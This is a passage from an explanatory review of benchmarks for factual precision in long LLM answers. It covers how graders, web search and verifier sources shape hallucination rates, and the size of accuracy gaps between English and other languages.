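The requirement for a supporting citation is the most likely main cause. OpenAI's grader apparently failed a claim only if it found the claim false, while HalluHard's judge fails any claim that the cited source does not fully support. Under the published rules for legal questions, a claim fails if any detail in its citation is wrong, such as the year, even if the model described the case correctly. A true statement also fails if the model attributes it to the wrong paper.

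Other failures are real factual errors. One failed claim, which cited the SimpleQA paper, was that the test includes time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the test's designers required answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues don't report how many of the failed claims were true, so their rates cannot be converted into rates of false statements.

Mistakes by the judge are too rare to explain the high rates. On about 120 claims from research answers, its verdicts matched people's 97.0% of the time on whether the source was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Even if disagreements were equally common on gpt-5-thinking's claims and all of them were false alarms, the 87% rate on research questions would fall only to about 75%.

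### What web search changes

Search should help a model cite sources correctly, and on average it did. The table gives HalluHard rates without search and then with it.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% to 35.6% | 75.3% to 52.6% | 74.0% to 48.8% | 32.2% to 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% to 33.0% | 84.0% to 29.6% | 85.6% to 29.2% | 25.7% to 29.0% |

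Search also reversed the order of the two models. GPT-5.2-thinking had the lower average over the four subjects without search, 53.8% compared with 60.0% for Opus, but Opus had the lower average with search, 30.2% compared with 38.2%. These averages combine shares of claims with shares of whole coding answers, but the order still reverses if coding is left out.

The research questions show where the models differ. Fan and colleagues report how often the reference was wrong and how often its content failed to support the claim. Subtracting the share of wrong references from the total failure rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source correctly but went beyond its content.

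| Research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models. It also halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source but went beyond its content, while barely changing that share for GPT-5.2-thinking. Opus's advantage may reflect sources that were easier to open as much as more careful use of them. GPT-5.2-thinking more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDF files that the models could not open from search results. Opus cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could read.

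Models from 2024 also misused material they had found. For 44% of the 119 unsupported facts that Zhao and colleagues examined, the search had returned the right passage but the model had not followed it. Irrelevant search results caused only 4%. These labels are debatable. For example, Zhao and colleagues marked the claim that the game-development library libGDX dates from 2009 as an error, although the source says that its creator began writing a forerunner that year. Sonar-Large, one of the four search-based models tested, gave fully correct answers more often with search switched off.

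### Whether rankings and gains carry over

The leading models tend to do well on several sets. GPT-4o had the highest precision on LongWiki, on FactBench's hard tier and on the WildHallucinations names that all five leading models answered. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the original LongFact study and on the full WildHallucinations set, and the second highest on LongWiki. But it declined 27% of the WildHallucinations prompts, and its recall on LongWiki was the second lowest of 13 models.

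Smaller differences between models often don't carry over from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.1 405B was three points more precise than the 70B version on LongWiki but one to three points less precise on each FactBench tier. On FactBench, its answers contained fewer unsupported claims but more undecided ones, and a separate classifier labelled 9.4% of its claims as subjective, compared with 7.5% for the 70B version. Subjective wording can thus lower a model's score on prompts that ask for recommendations.

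Measured precision can depend more on the checker than on the model. On FactBench's hard tier, GPT-4o's answers scored 57%, 67%, 76% and 87% under four automatic methods. Under any one method, the four models compared scored within about seven percentage points of one another. Their ranking also varied by method, and Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o under FActScore.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that closed models are more factual than open ones, but their larger comparison of seven models weakens that conclusion. Mistral Large 2, whose weights are public, came second on the hard tier with 75.2%, just behind GPT-4o, and first on the easy tier with 92.0%.

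Gains between generations also depend on the measure. On the names that all five leading models answered, precision rose from 93.7% for GPT-3.5 to 95.1% for GPT-4o, while the share of fully correct answers barely changed, from 39.0% to 39.7%. On the full set, GPT-4o wrote about 27 facts per answer and GPT-3.5 about 22. If those lengths also hold for the shared names, both models made about 1.3 to 1.4 unsupported claims per answer, but GPT-4o made about five more supported claims than GPT-3.5. This resembles the pattern in BeQu, where newer GPT models mainly stated more facts.

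GPT-5.2 had lower error rates than GPT-5 in every HalluHard subject. With reasoning on and search off, the average fell from 64.8% to 53.8%, a relative drop of 17%. The figures that Aigazine listed for OpenAI's own test on typical ChatGPT prompts show a drop of about a quarter, from 1.1% to 0.8%. The proportional drops are roughly similar, although the error rates in the two tests are far apart.

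More reasoning lowered the rate less reliably. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its standard one.

Hard questions can show differences between models that don't appear on easy ones. On LongFact's concept questions without browsing, the nano, mini and full versions of gpt-5-thinking all had error rates of about 1%. On HalluHard, with little or no reasoning, error rates averaged 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. But questions can also be too hard to separate models well. On its research questions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 were only 1.5 points apart, at 92.6% and 91.1%.

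Some of GPT-5.2's gain may come from caution. Fan and colleagues sample at most five claims from each answer, partly to stop models from gaining an advantage by writing little. Sampling gives long and short answers similar weight, but a model that cites only the sources it is most likely to get right will still have a lower error rate. GPT-5.2 was unusually cautious in BeQu. HalluHard does not measure recall, so its results cannot show whether GPT-5.2 also left out more of what users needed.

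## Long answers in languages other than English

Most tests of factual precision use English, and scores in other languages are usually lower. Part of the gap comes from the model, which may know less in another language or state less of what it knows. The rest comes from the verifier, which may extract claims badly or find less evidence. A single precision score does not separate these causes. In a 2024 test of GPT-4 in Bengali, the verifier and its evidence source accounted for almost all the measured errors.

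### A true claim that a small Wikipedia omits

Suppose a model writes about a Bengali singer, once in English and once in Bengali. The English answer makes 30 claims, of which 27 are true, and the singer's long English Wikipedia article supports 24. The Bengali answer makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true, but the Bengali article is only a few sentences long and supports 8. One of the other ten true claims is that the singer taught at a music school in Khulna. A newspaper report would confirm this, but the Bengali article doesn't mention the school, so the verifier counts the claim as an error.

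If the verifier accepts no false claims, then:

measured precision = share of claims that are true × share of true claims that the source confirms

This gives 0.90 × 0.89 = 80% in English and 0.90 × 0.44 = 40% in Bengali. The model is equally accurate in both languages, and the 40-point gap comes entirely from the source. But the model made nine fewer true claims in Bengali, and precision doesn't measure that loss to the reader.

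### How much of the error belongs to the model

*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects separately. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Native speakers checked the claims about 32 people per language, first against Wikipedia in that language and then against the whole internet. Gemini Pro also checked the claims, using eight passages from the person's Wikipedia page as evidence.

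The table splits the distance between each software score and 100% into three parts, calculated from the published scores.

| Biographies | Not supported on the internet | Lost by using only Wikipedia | Lost by using software | Software score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 2.7 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 2.5 | 36.3 | 8.2 | 53.0 |
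| Gemini, Spanish | 17.1 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini, Arabic | 30.8 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini, Bengali | 18.0 | 24.2 | 14.0 | 43.8 |

GPT-4 was 20 points less precise in Bengali than in Spanish when measured by software, but people who could search the internet found no difference. Both models did make more real errors in Arabic, but the local figures differed between languages, so the Arabic list may have been harder.

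Replacing the Wikipedia passages with Google results raised the software's score for GPT-4 from 53.0 to 88.0 in Bengali and from 72.8 to 90.3 in Spanish, which narrowed the gap between the two languages to about two points. In Bengali, the software rejected 46% of GPT-4's correct claims with Wikipedia and 11% with Google. It also accepted more false claims with Google. For Gemini, the share of false claims it accepted rose from 3% to 19% in Bengali and from 15% to 37% in Arabic.

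English Wikipedia was a better source than Bengali Wikipedia, even for people known mainly in their own region. But the Spanish and Arabic editions were better than the English one for popular local figures, so using English Wikipedia for every language would introduce new errors.

The other steps of the process also worked less well in Bengali. GPT-3.5 made 0.25 errors per sentence when it extracted claims from Spanish and 0.58 when it extracted them from Bengali. GPT-4 made fewer errors, 0.08 per sentence in Spanish and 0.14 in Bengali. In a test on translated claims, the retrieval software put the most relevant passage among its top five for 86% of English claims and 52% of Bengali ones.

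These precision scores don't reflect everything GPT-4 did worse in Bengali. In a larger set of 100 people per language, its relevant biographies contained an average of 81 facts in Spanish and 46 in Bengali. It declined to write 27 of the Spanish biographies and 3 of the Bengali ones, but annotators judged 29 of its Bengali biographies irrelevant, compared with 1 in Spanish. GPT-4 seems to have declined to write about unfamiliar people in Spanish but written something anyway in Bengali. Kim and colleagues excluded both the declined and the irrelevant biographies from the scores for this set.

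### Translating the answers into English

Researchers can avoid relying on small Wikipedia editions by translating each answer into English and checking it against English Wikipedia. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this for biographies of people who led their countries in 2015. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the biographies in nine languages, GPT-3.5 translated them, and Mistral 7B split them into claims and helped check them.

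To test the translation step, the researchers had GPT-4 translate human-labeled English biographies into the other eight languages, then ran the whole process on the translations. Average scores were within four percentage points of the human scores in every language. However, a machine translation of an English text may be easier to translate back than a biography that a model wrote directly in Bengali.

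The factual precision of GPT-4's biographies was 61% to 63% in English, French, German, Spanish and Swahili, 58% in Bengali, 52% in Arabic and 49% in Chinese and Korean. The English biographies contained more correct facts than those in other languages, even where precision was similar.

Shafayat and colleagues also translated the other Wikipedia editions and used them as sources in place of the English one. The error in the estimated score was larger for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean than for French, German and Spanish, and combining the European editions brought it close to zero. The error also shrank as articles got longer. Even the longest Swahili articles averaged only about 870 words, compared with 5,000 for the same people's English articles.

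In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) scored the same answers in both ways. Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Aya families wrote about each of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. The researchers grouped the languages by how much web text exists in each.

| Languages | Score against English Wikipedia, after translation | Score against Wikipedia in the same language |
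|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource, such as French and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource, such as Arabic and Hindi | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% |

High-resource languages scored only 2.5 points below English when checked against English Wikipedia, but almost 12 points below when checked against Wikipedia in their own languages, so the source and the checking software caused most of that gap. The gap for low-resource languages was about 25 points either way. Some of it probably comes from the models, though the software also extracted facts inconsistently, finding an average of 53 in the low-resource answers before translation and 34 in the same answers afterward.

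Writing the prompt in English, while still asking for an answer in the low-resource language, raised the score against English Wikipedia from 47.6% to 56.9%. Models may therefore be able to produce more correct facts than they do when prompted in Swahili or Tamil. The comparison is not exact, because Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong language, and the number discarded differed between the two kinds of prompt.

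English Wikipedia is not a neutral source either. When the researchers checked summaries against it, those from other Wikipedia editions scored far below the 90% to 100% that English ones did. A model that faithfully repeated the Polish article on someone would lose points for every detail missing from the English one.

### An estimate for 30 languages

A larger study found no general disadvantage for languages with little text online. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters on 51,133 questions in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote each question from a Wikipedia article in the same language, and the article had to contain the answer. A trained detector then flagged the wrong parts of each response, token by token.

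The researchers corrected the raw counts for the detector's mistakes. If p is the share of flagged tokens that are really wrong, and r the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags, then:

estimated error rate = (flagged tokens × p) ÷ (all tokens × r)

For example, if the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with p at 60% and r at 75%, the estimate is 8%. Averaged over the 30 languages, the models' rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, with only 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more training data, so those answers contained more wrong tokens in total but not a higher share.

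The design explains part of the contrast with the biography studies. Every question came from an article in the same language, so the source always covered at least the main point of the answer, which is not guaranteed with biography prompts.

The correction is also uncertain for the smaller languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had human labels for only five languages, all with plenty of text online. For the rest, they estimated p and r from errors that GPT-4 had planted, which the detector found more easily than the errors people marked. p also depends on how common errors are. Ordinary answers contain fewer errors than texts full of planted ones, so a larger share of the detector's flags on them will be false, and the absolute rates may be too high.

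Smaller models had higher error rates overall, but the larger of two Gemma models did worse than the smaller one. Models that officially support more languages also had higher error rates. The correlation was 0.88 with a p-value of 0.049, which is consistent with a comparison of only five data points.

### Chinese models on Chinese questions

If training data matters more than general capability, models trained on more Chinese text should do better in Chinese than expected from their English results. Ning and colleagues tested this with LongHalluQA, a set of 2,746 Chinese questions on seven topics, including Chinese culture and natural science. They expanded short questions from two older collections with material from web searches, and two reviewers removed faulty questions. Nine models answered 250 of the questions, and MAD-Fact scored the answers as it had on LongFact.

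| Model | Developer's country | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | China | 75.9% | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | China | 82.3% | 44.7% | 0.560 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 77.3% | 36.7% | 0.479 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 80.7% | 35.1% | 0.470 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | US | 80.6% | 34.6% | 0.452 |
| Moonshot-V1 | China | 81.9% | 32.8% | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | US | 78.7% | 36.0% | 0.431 |
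| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 76.3% | 29.1% | 0.401 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | US | 75.8% | 19.5% | 0.294 |

Chinese models ranked in the top four, while GPT-4 Turbo, which ranked first in English, came fifth. The leaders ranked higher because they covered more of the reference facts. QwQ-32B had almost the lowest precision of the nine models.

Ning and colleagues attribute GPT-4 Turbo's fall to cultural bias and uneven language skills. The detailed results support a training-data effect less clearly than the ranking does. From the English test to the Chinese test, recall fell by 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo, but it also fell by 5 to 7 points for three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Moonshot-V1, about as much as for Meta's Llama. It rose by about one point for Doubao and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by almost 10 for QwQ-32B. Alibaba made both QwQ and Qwen2.5 and probably trained them on much of the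 same Chinese text, so QwQ's lead more likely comes from how it writes answers than from what it learned.

The two tests also cover different topics, so it is impossible to separate the effect of language from that of subject matter. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to check facts while they built the questions, which may have favoured that model, although they instructed it to look beyond what it knew. The verifier is a less likely cause, because the version they used rejected 18% of correct claims in a separate Chinese test, which is within its range on English claims.

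Comparisons on the same subjects give better evidence for the effect of training data. In the test by Chataigner and colleagues, all the models wrote about the same 485 people, and the Qwen models had the highest scores in Chinese. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) compares long answers by Llama, Qwen and GPT models about rivers, disasters and cars. On the best-known subjects, GPT led Qwen by 13 to 19 points in English but by at most 7 in Chinese. All three models, including Qwen, scored lower in Chinese than in English, so Chinese training data seems to reduce the disadvantage in Chinese without removing it.

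### Whether newer models close the gap

No study published in 2026 seems to have tested successive models from one family on long factual answers in several languages. The closest is an appendix to *Multi-FAct*, which gives scores for three OpenAI models on biographies of national leaders.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 62% | 58% |
| French, Spanish and German (average) | 58% | 62% | 59% |
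| Swahili | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Chinese | 40% | 49% | 53% |
| Arabic | 24% | 53% | 51% |
| Korean | 18% | 48% | 52% |
| Bengali | 12% | 58% | 58% |

Averaged over Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Bengali, the gap to English shrank from 33.5 points to 10 and then to 4.5. The first drop came from a large improvement in those languages, and most of the second came from GPT-4o's lower score in English. Other strong models of the time still had wide gaps, including Claude 3 Opus, which scored 70% in English and 36% in Bengali. Shafayat and colleagues warn that answer lengths varied widely between languages and models, so equal precision does not mean equally informative answers.

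The indirect evidence from 2026 is mixed. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that as newer models came out, average translation scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages, but only from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones, which had little room to improve. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tests how well models understand the same passage in English and 16 other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score but also the largest gap between English and the other languages.

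Web search does not remove the gap either. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six search-enabled chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news in six languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details.

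Verifiers are also less accurate in languages other than English. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking test, reports higher scores in English than in African languages, although GPT-5.2 did much better than other models. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found that translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

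A verifier that is less accurate in one language can distort the measured trend across model generations as well as the measured gap between languages. Suppose a new model cuts the true error rate from 30% to 20% in both English and Bengali. In English, the verifier rejects 5% of correct claims and accepts 20% of false ones. In Bengali, where its source is a small Wikipedia, it rejects 45% of correct claims and accepts 5% of false ones.

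| | Older model | Newer model | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.5% | 20.0% | 7.5 points |
| Bengali | 60.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| Measured gap | 32.5 points | 35.0 points | |

The gap appears to widen, although the model improved equally in both languages.

Researchers could settle the question by asking at least three releases from one model family about the same subjects in several languages, such as English, Spanish, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili. Half of the subjects should be known worldwide and half mainly in places where people speak one of the languages. Native speakers would check the translated prompts and label a sample of claims from every model in every language, using web sources in any language. Researchers would also translate a set of claims with known labels into all five languages and run the verifier on them to measure its false alarms and misses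 in each. They would then compare the error rates, corrected for the verifier's mistakes, and the number of supported facts per answer.

With 1,000 labelled claims per model and language, a measured error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, or more if errors cluster. Testing three models in five languages would take 15,000 labelled claims, which would cost more than $110,000 at the rate Niwa and colleagues paid for three judgements per claim.
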